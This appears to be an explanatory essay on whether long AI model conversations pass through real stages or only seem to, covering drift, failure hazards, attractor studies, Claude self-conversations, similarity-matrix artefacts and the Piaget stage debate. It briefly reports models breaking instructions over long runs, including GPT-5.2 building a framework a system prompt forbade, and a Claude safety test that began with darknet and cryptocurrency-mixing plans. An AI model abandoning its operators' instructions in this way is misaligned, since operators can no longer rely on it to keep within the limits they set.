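# Stages in long AI model interactions: real changes of regime or products of the analysis?

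## What is claimed when a long interaction is said to have stages?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants and software agents run on such models, and their interactions can last for hundreds of messages. People who read the transcripts often describe a sequence of stages. They may report that an agent follows an instruction for a while and then abandons it, or that a conversation changes character several times, always in the same order. The best-known case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When its staff let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other freely, the conversations went from consciousness and philosophy to "spirals of gratitude" and then to something like spiritual bliss, as the researcher who ran the experiment recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*.

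A reader can cut any transcript into phases, whether or not the model's behaviour changes at the cuts. Psychologists argued for decades over the same problem in Jean Piaget's stages of child development. The question is at least easier to state precisely for language models, because an experimenter can save an interaction, alter it and run it again.

### How a model produces a long interaction

A turn is one message by one party, or one step by an agent. A run is one complete interaction, and a self-conversation is a run between two copies of the same model. The context is the text the model receives when it writes its next turn, usually the whole interaction so far. Turn numbers from different sources often need converting because usage varies. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), for example, counts a user's message and everything up to the next user message as a single turn.

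Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they stay the same throughout a run. At each turn the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the turn is complete. The finished turn then joins the context. With c for the context and x for a turn:

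xₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | cₜ),  cₜ₊₁ = cₜ followed by xₜ₊₁

The function p is the same at turn 2 and at turn 200, and only text carries over from one turn to the next. When the model converses with a person or a software tool, the person or tool supplies some of the turns, but the model's own turns still come from p. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes Claude's developer interface as stateless: the developer sends the full history each time, and the earlier "assistant" turns in it may be text that Claude never wrote.

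Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and room for K tokens of context is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Each possible context is a state, so there are on the order of T to the power K states. They also proved that such a chain has a single long-run equilibrium, whatever text it starts from. No region of contexts can therefore hold a run forever, but reaching equilibrium can take a very long time. In their toy model, with two tokens and room for three, the chain settled after about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness in the sampling, but at a low level it had not settled after a million. A real model has vastly more possible contexts, and users would not notice the difference between a region that holds a run for a thousand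 turns and one that holds it permanently.

A regime is a stretch of a run in which one fixed rule describes how the next turn depends on what came before. Since p never changes, one could say that every run has exactly one regime, so a claim about stages must be about a coarser description, such as a score for how well each turn follows an instruction. The regime can change while the weights stay fixed only if the run enters contexts in which the model continues differently, so that the scores start to follow another rule. A stage is a regime that has a set place in an order shared by many runs. Drift is change that accumulates over turns while the rule that produces it stays the same.

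### The four parts of a stage claim

Someone who reports stages is usually making four claims at once, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The boundary is abrupt. Behaviour changes more between, say, turns 22 and 23 than it does over many turns on either side.

Behaviour within a stage follows the same rule throughout, though scores can still change. For example, messages may grow by ten words every turn from the beginning of the stage to the end.

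One claim is that the stages come in the same order in every run. This is often the most striking part of a report, but it is weak evidence on its own, because anything that only rises will pass through low, middle and high in that order every time. The order also has to appear inside single runs. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), agents had 20 chances to take one marshmallow at once or hold out for two. Among agents that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6% of the stated reasons were about craving. Among those that gave in during the last six, 16.0% were about craving, 19.7% about fatigue and 42.4% about weighing costs and benefits. Each run ended as soon as the agent took the marshmallow and so supplied only one reason, which means that the apparent shift from impulse to exhaustion is a difference between runs and no agent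 went through it.

To say that a long interaction has stages is partly to claim that several measures change together. A boundary is more believable if message length, vocabulary and topic all break at the same turn than if their breaks are scattered over fifteen turns. The measures need to be reasonably independent, though. Longer messages contain more distinct words, so a break in length will tend to produce one in vocabulary.

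### Six shapes for the same forty turns

A run might appear to have stages for at least five reasons other than a true change of regime. The quantity in the table is always the chance, in per cent, that a turn follows an instruction given at the start. The hazard is the probability that an event happens at this turn, given that it has not happened yet.

| Shape | A run of 40 turns in numbers |
|---|---|
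| Steady drift | 90 at turn 1, then 2 points lower each turn: 50 at turn 21, 12 at turn 40 |
| Drift that levels off | 90 at turn 1, then each turn closes a tenth of the gap to 30: 51 at turn 11, 37 at turn 21, 31 at turn 40 |
| Random walk | 50 at turn 1, then 4 points up or down on a coin toss: typically about 25 points from the start by turn 40 |
| Single event with constant hazard | 95 at every turn: half of all runs have had a first breach by turn 14, and 13% have none by turn 40 |
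| Change imposed from outside | 90 up to turn 24; software then deletes the instruction from the context: 40 from turn 25 |
| True switch of regime | 90 up to turn 22 and 20 from turn 23, with nothing altered from outside; after a small disturbance the run returns to whichever level it was at |

Most researchers expect drift when an instruction appears once and then gets further back in the conversation. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for steering models, includes a test in which a scorer rates how far each answer in a ten-request conversation expresses a requested concept. With steering at every token, the score fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. One comparison system was asked for the concept only in the first turn and, even after training on long conversations, lost it from turn 2 onward. *DIAL* calls the general problem drift, but this last result looks more like a sudden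 drop than a gradual decline.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They measured how far a model's token probabilities diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and regressed the change from each turn to the next on the current divergence:

change = a + b × (current divergence), with equilibrium at −a/b

A negative b means that high values tend to fall, which they interpret as a restoring force. Without reminders, they estimated b at −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. But pure noise around a fixed level gives a b of −1, because the next value does not depend on the current one. The result therefore counts against steady accumulation but gives little support to a gradual approach to a level.

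A random walk has no direction, but a single walk can drift away from its starting point and stay away for a long time, so a reader may see phases in it. The main evidence that long interactions are not random walks, at least when models talk to models, is that runs end up in similar places. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics and found that each model's conversations with itself moved towards a region of its own. Repeats with new random draws ended in comparable regions, and the separation between models remained when both speakers were neutral discussants. An attractor is a kind of behaviour that runs from different starting points settle into and return to after small disturbances. These checks test whether runs settle, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether they return after a disturbance.

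One of Ko and Geiping's statistics deserves less weight than they give it. It divides the mean squared distance between two models' endpoints by one model's own spread, and they treat values above one as separation. But that mean squared distance always equals the sum of the two spreads plus the squared distance between the centres, so the ratio can never fall below one, and two models with identically distributed endpoints would score 2. The repeated runs are better evidence, but runs that end in the same place could still have got there gradually, without distinct stages.

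Of the alternatives to a switch, a single event is the easiest to mistake for one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking an instruction on each turn, independently of the other turns. That chance never changes, yet an analyst can divide nearly every run into a compliant part before the first breach and a broken part after it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard for agents' failures as a baseline from which to measure deviations. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord abandoned the constant hazard for a falling one in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

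Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the curves of success against task length behind that change of mind cannot support it. Tasks that each have a constant hazard, but at different rates, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this from a hazard that changes during a task if one assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent. Under these assumptions, Zhao rejects a steady or falling average hazard for five frontier models in one release of data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The shape of the hazard is therefore unsettled, and Bogdanov and colleagues found that it varies by model. It is nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spikes early for others, and has two peaks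 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Studies that measure time to a first failure separate whether a conversation fails from when it fails, but the measure leaves out what the model does afterwards. Without that, we can't tell an isolated breach from a change of regime. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which tracked nine models under adversarial questioning, defines its event as the first wrong answer, and the marshmallow runs stop once the event they time has occurred.

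Changes from outside are common in deployed systems and easy to miss. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, describes a feature that shortens the context when the input nears 90% of the model's limit, often by replacing old messages with a summary. The stored history stays whole, so someone who reads it later will see the original instruction at the top, even though the model may have been working from a summary for half the run. OpenAI's guide to context management warns that keeping only the last few turns makes earlier constraints disappear abruptly.

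Sometimes even the weights change during a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a router that picks a model according to the conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router works message by message and may switch models mid-chat when the conversation turns emotional. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A transcript from such a system can contain a real break that is not evidence of how either model behaves over time.

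### Three senses of "real"

Two people can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether the stages are real, because "stage" has at least three meanings here.

The claim that a long interaction has stages can mean that the text shows a pattern. Anyone with the transcripts can check this, and the claim doesn't imply any particular cause. Bogdanov and colleagues found a shift towards talk of fatigue in their data, but they think it most likely that the models are reproducing the way people write about self-control and that no resource is being depleted.

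A stronger claim is that the model has a discrete internal state. Its activations would then fall into separate clusters with little in between, and moving them from one cluster to another would change the model's behaviour. Since the model processes the context afresh at every turn, the text would have to recreate the state each time.

The stages may instead be a useful description that predicts runs nobody has looked at yet. Yao (2026) takes roughly this view in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*. Yao describes a gradual process in which a user's current message constrains the replies less and less, but still divides it into three regimes. Yao compares these to the stages of a disease, which can be useful without clear boundaries. This position is fair, but the staged description should then predict new runs better than a smooth curve with as many adjustable parameters.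 Yao's framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested this way.

### What a short test can stand for

Most tests of models are much shorter than the runs people care about, and how well ten turns predict a longer run depends heavily on which shape in the table the run follows. Under steady drift, the score falls from 90 to 72 by turn 10, and a straight line through those points correctly predicts 12 at turn 40. If the drift levels off, the same method predicts zero by about turn 23, but the run never goes below 30. With a constant hazard of 5%, enough ten-turn runs make it possible to estimate the rate accurately and use it to calculate the share of forty-turn runs without a breach. If there is a switch at turn 23, every ten-turn test shows a steady 90, and even a thousand such tests would not reveal the switch.

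Much of the existing evidence has this weakness. *Time-To-Inconsistency* followed conversations for eight turns, *DIAL* for ten, and Dongre and colleagues for eight to ten, so none of them could have detected a break at turn 23. Run length also depends on the rules of the experiment. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model ended conversations with itself at turn 7 on average when it had the option. Any phase that starts much later will appear mainly in runs where the model could not end the conversation.

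The shape of the change also determines what an operator needs to watch for. If performance declines gradually, the operator can measure it at intervals and restate the instruction before the score gets too low. In Dongre and colleagues' customer-service simulations, such reminders cut divergence by 6 to 12%. If the change is abrupt, the operator can't predict it from the trend so far and needs an alarm that detects the change itself. A reminder may then come too late, because the text that caused the change is still in the context.

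## What stages have been reported when models talk to each other?

The fullest account of the Claude Opus 4 conversations is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. Anthropic connected two copies and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of runs, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, in most runs they were discussing themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or mostly blank messages.

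Anthropic's figure of 90–100% applies only to the philosophical opening. For the last phase, Anthropic says only "most". Retellings tend to omit this distinction. Ko and Geiping, for example, apply "upward of 90%" to the whole progression from philosophy to gratitude to symbols, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

### What the word counts can and can't locate

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 runs of 30 turns. A selection:

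| Word or emoji | Average uses per transcript | Share of transcripts with it | Most uses in one transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| "love" | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| Dizzy star 💫 | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
| Folded hands 🙏 | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |
| Spiral 🌀 | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

These totals cover whole transcripts, so they show that the vocabulary is very common but not when it appears. A run with 96 uses of "consciousness" might have about three in every turn, or six a turn for sixteen turns and none afterwards. Only the second pattern has a boundary, but both would add the same number to the table.

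The averages are also less representative than they look. The 200 transcripts averaged 15 spirals each, or 3,000 in total, but a single transcript contained 2,725 of them, more than 90%.

The evidence that the stages follow an order comes from reading transcripts. Anthropic prints excerpts under the headings "early", "mid" and "late" interaction, without turn numbers, and a second example has only "early" and "late". The researchers chose these headings. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, told Asterisk that he had set up tools to categorise the conversations once they had finished. In the middle excerpt, both copies of the model already praise their conversation for its arc "from uncertainty to cosmic participation", so a reader looking for phases will find them described in the transcript.

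The seven-turn runs, which the models could end themselves, are more informative. Anthropic reports that they contained the same philosophical discussion and profuse thanks but typically stopped before any spiritual language, emoji or silence. Two of the three supposed phases therefore fit into seven turns. This suggests that the gratitude may be a farewell, and that the bliss may be what two copies write when the software keeps requesting turns after they have said goodbye.

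The same state has also been reported outside idle conversation. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a task or role, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. One of these began with plans for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended with a "gateless gate". The interactions started far from open-ended philosophy, so the model must be part of the cause. But the 13% figure is not evidence that interactions enter the state abruptly at any particular point, because a constant chance of about 0.3% per turn would produce the same figure.

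### Later models end somewhere else

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The prompts were variations on an instruction to act freely. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common topic was the performative side of the exchange for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the model's own uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%).

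The endings changed too. The blissful ending, which Anthropic now describes as long sequences of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, appears in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. That description is narrower than the one for Opus 4, so the 32% is not directly comparable with the earlier "most". Conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 usually end in exchanges of single emoji (66% and 57%). With Mythos Preview, 55% end in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation can't end. In one of these, the two copies write a sonnet together and say goodbye. One promises to let the other have the last word, the other accepts and makes the same promise, and the conversation then continues with a turtle emoji.

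This makes the farewell explanation more plausible, at least for the recent models. The sequence from philosophy to gratitude to bliss appeared in a few models from one company and disappeared when the company trained new ones, so it is not a general feature of long conversations between models. It is harder to find out whether the newest Claude models show anything similar, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 list no section on self-conversations in their tables of contents.

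Other companies' models also often finish in recognisable ways. In 30-turn runs from five open-ended prompts in February 2026, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept designing and refining procedures, while copies of xAI's Grok drifted into ecstatic word salad. When a system prompt forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks of any kind, it still produced a branching decision system by turn 22. The finished versions of OLMo, an openly documented model, had no consistent ending, but every run of one version from partway through its training ended in a loop, with the copies repeating the same text word for word. Five runs per model give only a rough picture. The word-for-word loops are still useful because they are the only ending here with a boundary that anyone can locate, namely the first turn after which nothing new appears.

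### How Ko and Geiping measured where debates end up

Ko and Geiping measured the conversations instead of reading them. They report final turns for eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron 3 Nano. In their 20-turn debates, one copy of a model argued for and another argued against topics ranging from space colonisation to the death penalty. The Claude Opus debates ended at turn 10 because of the cost.

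They converted every response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Most of what an embedding captures is the subject under discussion, so they subtracted the average for the topic:

xᵢ = eᵢ − (average of e over all responses on the same topic)

What remains should reflect the model, its role and the point in the conversation. They treated the response in the last turn as the run's endpoint and asked whether each model's endpoints form a region of their own. The statistic that can't fall below one is their basin separation score. For a model A it is

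S(A) = (mean squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model B) / W(A)

where W(A) is the mean squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The scores are easier to judge when split into their parts:

S(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + (squared distance between the centres)/W(A)

Only the last term measures how far apart the two models are. With the variances that Ko and Geiping publish, Gemini Flash's score of 4.08, the highest in the table, breaks down into 1 + 1.99 + 1.09. Nearly half of it comes from the wide scatter of endpoints for GPT-4o mini, the nearest other model. Nemotron's 1.50 breaks down into 1 + 0.19 + 0.31. Nemotron's centre is closer to Gemini Flash's centre than a typical Nemotron endpoint is to Nemotron's centre.

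The regions are probably real but broad. Ko and Geiping also computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The first score is small, but random relabelling almost never matched it, so chance is a poor explanation. The basic pattern also appeared in the neutral-role and repeat-run checks and under a second embedding method with 768 numbers per response.

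An attractor should also bring together runs that start in different places, but the evidence for this is mixed. Between turn 1 and the last turn, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It grew for the other five models, by a factor of 1.3 for GPT-4.1 nano and 2.6 for Claude Opus. However, six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, 0.3132, which suggests that turn 1 is the opening statement the researchers wrote. If so, the comparison is a poor test of whether the models' own responses converge or diverge.

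Where a conversation ends up also depends partly on which models are paired. When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way.

The average paths start in a shared region and gradually separate, with no visible break. This doesn't support the existence of stages, but it doesn't rule them out either, because an average can be smooth even when individual runs jump. Ko and Geiping also had another model score the tone of each message. From the first three turns to the last three, agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 and positivity from 0.156 to 0.479, while hedging fell from 0.387 to 0.098. This comparison can't distinguish a debate phase followed by a friendly phase from a gradual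 shift, because a jump at turn 10 and twenty small steps would give the same numbers.

### An attractor is not a stage

A run can have an attractor without having stages. In the earlier example, the score drifts and levels off at 30. If something pushed it back up to 50, it would fall to 30 again, so 30 is an attractor in the full sense, but one rule describes the whole run.

Stages can also occur without an attractor to explain them. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview responds when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". The conversations followed a fairly consistent arc. The model expressed confusion for roughly seven turns, then began something entertaining, usually a story, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round-numbered turn. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji. In one conversation, the model planned a haiku for turn 15, a screenplay for turn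 20 and "Transcendence" for turn 50. It held the Transcendence ceremony at turn 49, and its later entries were shorter and quieter.

A break like that may well be abrupt, and its cause is easy to see. The user's messages never changed, but the model had written a timetable into its own context and then followed it. Deleting the timetable would not necessarily return the run to its earlier course.

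Some work that does not follow runs over time also uses the word "attractor". Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) took 1,000 long conversations, fed each to the model DeepSeek V3, and asked the model to describe which part of the conversation felt "most alive". Several clustering methods agreed on five groups of answers. The conversation's content predicted the group moderately well (a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the groups was "sensual / embodied", so some of the structure came from the input. One commenter also pointed out that a different question might produce different groups. A more basic problem is that each conversation supplies one answer at one moment, so the clusters can't show that a run would settle in any of the five groups or in what order it would visit them.

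### Reading phases off a similarity matrix

Phases can look most convincing in a similarity grid. The analyst embeds every turn of a run and colors the cell in row i and column j by the similarity between turns i and j, with brighter cells for more similar pairs. Two bright squares along the diagonal, one for the early turns and one for the late turns, look like two phases.

For a single score, it is easy to work out how the grid should look under different kinds of change. The table below uses three of the 40-turn runs from the table of six shapes: the switch from 90 to 20 after turn 22, the steady loss of 2 points a turn, and the drift that levels off at 30. It gives the difference in score between two turns, so small numbers correspond to bright cells.

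| Run | Turns 1 and 6 | Turns 20 and 25 | Turns 35 and 40 | Turns 1 and 21 | Turns 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Steady drift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Drift that levels off | 25 | 3 | 1 | 53 | 7 |

The switch produces two flat squares with hard edges, and within each square the distance between two turns makes no difference. Steady drift produces a bright band of constant width along the diagonal, which fades evenly on both sides because only the distance between turns matters. Drift that levels off produces a narrow streak in the early corner and a large bright square in the late one. This pattern is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like an unsettled first phase followed by a stable second phase, even though one unchanging rule generates both.

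Even steady drift will look like two phases if the analyst only compares averages. If a conversation drifts by 1 unit per turn for 30 turns, the mean squared difference is 40 between two turns from the same half and 262 between two turns from different halves. The second figure is more than six times the first, although the drift doesn't change at turn 15.

Centring can make things worse. Suppose the analyst subtracts the run's own average from every turn and then uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. If the run drifts along a straight line, every turn before the midpoint now lies on one side of the average and every later turn on the other. The similarity is +1 within each half and −1 between them. A perfectly steady drift has turned into two perfect squares with a hard edge. (Ko and Geiping's centring doesn't have this effect,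 because they subtract an average over all models' responses on a topic and measure distances instead of angles.)

An easy way to check whether an edge is real is to drop the last ten turns and redraw the grid. In the steady 40-turn run, the false edge falls between turns 20 and 21, where the score crosses its average of 51. With only the first 30 turns, it moves to between turns 15 and 16, whereas a real switch between turns 22 and 23 does not move.

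Conversations complicate this further because neighbouring turns come from different speakers. If the speakers have different roles, the grid will show a checkerboard, and if they gradually start to sound alike, the checkerboard will fade into a solid bright square. It is safer to draw a separate grid for each speaker.

### Could a small bias explain the whole sequence?

The best-known explanation of the Claude conversations does not require stages. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) starts from a game in which people have an AI system copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on until the result is a grotesque caricature. A bias too slight to notice in one copy adds up over many. As Ko and Geiping summarise the idea, when a model talks to itself, each instance reflects back a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds. They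 call this a potential explanation of a phenomenon that remains poorly understood.

Compounding alone can produce apparent stages. As a hypothetical example, suppose the spiritual intensity of a conversation starts at 1 and grows by 20% every turn, readers begin to notice it at 20, and language can't get more ecstatic than 100. The intensity passes 20 at turn 18 and reaches the ceiling at turn 27. Although the growth rule is the same at every turn until then, a reader would report a long ordinary conversation, a rapid transformation and a final plateau, always in that order.

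The same arithmetic may explain how the blissful ending could vanish between model generations. If intensity grows by 10% per turn instead of 20%, it reaches only about 16 by turn 30, too low for a reader to notice. A modest change in training could therefore remove the last phase from 30-turn runs while leaving the underlying tendency in place. Longer runs would show whether the tendency remained. Even at the faster rate, a conversation that ends at turn 7 reaches an intensity of only 3, which fits the absence of spiritual language from the runs that Claude Opus 4 could end.

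Compounding and a switch would look different in individual runs. If the intensity grows by a fixed proportion each turn, its logarithm rises in a straight line from the first turn, well before a reader notices anything. With a switch, the logarithm stays flat and then jumps. Testing this requires a score for every turn of every run, but Anthropic's figures are totals per transcript.

Some evidence also suggests that compounding is selective. Ko and Geiping asked their models after each turn how much they agreed with statements about the topic. When neutral copies of the same model talked to each other, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model (Grok's more supportive, Claude Haiku's slightly below the midpoint) and did not become steadily more extreme. Explaining the bliss by amplification therefore requires a reason why warmth would compound when opinions don't.

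## What did the dispute over Piaget's stages establish?

Child psychologists also had to decide whether an ordered sequence of phases needs to be explained by stages. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the development of thinking into four stages: sensorimotor in infancy, preoperational in early childhood, concrete-operational in the primary-school years and formal-operational from about 11 or 12. Morris and Thompson (2016) call development through fixed, age-related stages a persistent myth with little support after decades of research. The arguments behind that conclusion are more useful to people who read transcripts than the conclusion is, partly because some of the objections to Piaget were weaker than they looked.

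### What Piaget required of a stage

The standard illustration is conservation of liquid. An experimenter fills two identical glasses to the same level, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours one into a taller, thinner glass and asks whether the amounts are still the same. Younger children usually say the tall glass has more. Older children say the amount is the same and can give a reason, for example that you could pour it back. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes a version with two rows of ten checkers. On the traditional view, children of five or younger do badly on tests like this, and by seven or eight they perform much as adults do.

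Piaget thought that a child who starts to conserve has entered the concrete-operational stage. He denied that such stages were "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker". The quotation appears in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978), a critique that drew 44 published replies.

Piaget's first requirement was that stages occur in a fixed order, though the ages could vary. He allowed that children in New Guinea might grasp a piece of geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva, as long as they grasped the same things before it.

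Piaget also required a single structure that governs many tasks. If a child passes the liquid task because she can mentally reverse the pouring, she should also be able to mentally reverse rolling out a clay ball or spreading out a row of checkers. Finally, each stage had to integrate the one before. Adolescents who reason about hypotheses are supposed to operate on the products of their earlier, concrete reasoning.

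Brainerd lists two further, vaguer criteria. Consolidation means that each stage completes one set of skills while preparing the next. Equilibration means that stages are periods of relative stability, each more stable than the last.

### Skills that should arrive together

Children pass tasks of the same logical form years apart. Piaget knew this and called it horizontal décalage (French for "gap" or "lag"). By the usual figures, children understand at 6 or 7 that rolling a clay ball into a sausage doesn't change the amount of clay, at 9 or 10 that it doesn't change the weight, and at 11 or 12 that it doesn't change the volume. If one structure governed all three judgments, these gaps would need an explanation.

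The size of the gaps depends on the details of the tasks. In a reply to Brainerd, Annette Karmiloff-Smith, then at the University of Geneva, pointed out that newer experiments had found one form of volume conservation at about eight, the same age as weight conservation. They had also found a harder form of weight conservation that children acquire as late as the harder form of volume conservation. These findings undermine the list of ages, but they don't support the idea of a single structure, because children acquire the two forms of weight conservation years apart.

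In a 1971 paper, the Stanford psychologist John Flavell examined whether the change from stage to stage is abrupt and whether the skills of a stage develop concurrently. Either can happen without the other. Ten skills might each appear overnight but at different ages, or all ten might improve slowly over the same three years. The evidence favoured neither. Brainerd reports general agreement that skills develop smoothly throughout a stage's age range, and Kurt Fischer's reply cites Flavell's paper for the conclusion that skills rarely develop in synchrony. In another reply, Thomas Berndt wrote that Flavell did not think the theory needed skills to appear simultaneously, and argued that something else would then have to show that a stage describes the child's thinking in general.

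Researchers had often tested for synchrony with correlations, which are close to useless for this purpose because any two things that change with age will correlate in a group of children of different ages. Fischer and two colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skill and shoe size in children aged two to seven, higher than most correlations that psychologists had offered as evidence of synchrony.

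Correlating the changes in abilities is a better test. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested 425 people aged about 4 to 17 twice, a year apart. Correlations between different families of abilities averaged 0.54, but correlations between their one-year changes averaged only 0.15. Measurement error probably explains some of the drop, since the change scores for working memory and spatial reasoning were very unreliable. Even so, abilities that correlate across a wide age range need not improve in the same child in the same year.

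A shared logical form is also weaker evidence than it seems that children solve two tasks in the same way. Piaget described adolescent thought with a mathematical group of four operations on two variables: leave both alone, change the first, change the second, or change both. In one of his tasks, a snail crawled along a board while the board itself moved, and he reported that children solve it only in adolescence. Brainerd observed that the number task has the same form, since the experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows, and children pass it years earlier. Berndt answered that a child can pass the number task with one operation, by noting that the longer row could be shortened again, whereas an adolescent has to combine two to solve the snail task. Berndt's answer is good, but it implies that we can't tell from a task's form how a child solves it.

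### Orders that the tasks dictate

Brainerd's sharpest objection is that skills can appear in a fixed order because of how they are defined. If skill B consists of skill A plus something more, a child can't have B without A, so A will come first in every child and every culture, whatever is happening in the brain. Brainerd calls this a measurement sequence. For example, if multiplying means adding the same number repeatedly, children must learn to add before they can multiply, but nobody takes this as evidence of an adding stage and a multiplying stage.

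The definitions of Piaget's three stages of number fix their order. In the first, the child can't pair off the items in two sets. In the second, the child can pair them but loses the match when someone moves the items. In the third, the child keeps the match after the move. A child can't keep a match that she was never able to make, so valid tests could not have produced any other order. The requirement that later stages integrate earlier ones predicts the same order for the same reason, so it adds no separate test.

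The replies showed that critics can easily overuse this objection. Berndt noted that a child who memorises the multiplication tables might multiply before learning to add. Fischer reported that preschool children managed a pretend story with three independent dolls before a story with two, although the longer story seems to contain the shorter one. Brainerd had argued that conserving weight is conserving amount plus knowing how to use a pan balance, but Flavell expected the same order even among children who could all use scales competently.

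The claim that one skill contains another is therefore usually a hypothesis about how the child does the task. An analyst can dismiss an order of acquisition without looking at data only if the definitions rule out the alternative.

### Can a stage explain behaviour?

Brainerd accepted stages as descriptions. One researcher may divide a process of change into convenient pieces, and another may divide it differently and be equally right. But Brainerd objected to using a stage to explain what a child does. In an example from psychoanalysis, a one-year-old is said to suck his thumb because he is in the oral stage. If the only way to detect the oral stage is to watch for behaviour such as thumb-sucking, the explanation repeats the observation.

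Brainerd argued that a stage theory explains a change only if it names the causes and provides a way to measure them separately from the behaviour. He thought G. E. Coghill's work on salamander embryos met this standard because it tied each stage of movement, from the first muscle contractions to swimming, to observable events in the nervous system. Piaget had nothing comparable. One respondent, Herman Epstein, proposed that the brain grows in spurts at ages close to Piaget's transitions. Another, Kathleen Gibson, reported that the cortex matures gradually, with no known sudden change in its tissue after infancy.

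Robert Ennis considered Brainerd's demand too strict, since biologists explained inheritance by genes before they could measure genes independently. Tracy Kendler suggested an easier standard. Saying that a child is in the second of three stages implies that she has been through the first and will reach the third, which could turn out to be false. A stage label can therefore partly explain behaviour if it predicts behaviour that nobody used to assign it. Piaget's labels often failed this test as well, because a child who conserves amount may or may not conserve weight.

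John and Janice Baldwin described a case in which continuous causes produce what looks like a series of stages. Young monkeys seek a moderate level of stimulation, and as they get used to one level, they get bored and look for more. They first cling to the mother, then explore nearby objects, then explore other animals, and finally engage in social play. The order is regular, although habituation works the same way throughout. The mechanism also explains why monkeys in bare laboratory cages progress more slowly and why social play never appears under some conditions, which a list of stages would leave out. The compounding explanation of the Claude conversations has the same structure, with a small constant bias in place of habituation.

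Brainerd said he would accept that the skills of a stage probably shared a cause, even an unknown one, if they appeared in a burst with quieter periods before and after. He found no such bursts in the data on Piaget's stages, though later researchers used balance-scale problems and catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics, to look for abrupt transitions in particular tasks.

### Several strategies at once

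Robert Siegler objected to the picture of development as a staircase, with a child thinking one way for years and then stepping up to another. Time's *Learning Doesn't Progress the Way You Think It Does* quotes his alternative, "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking", which he compared to overlapping waves. At any age a child has several strategies, and development changes how often she uses each one.

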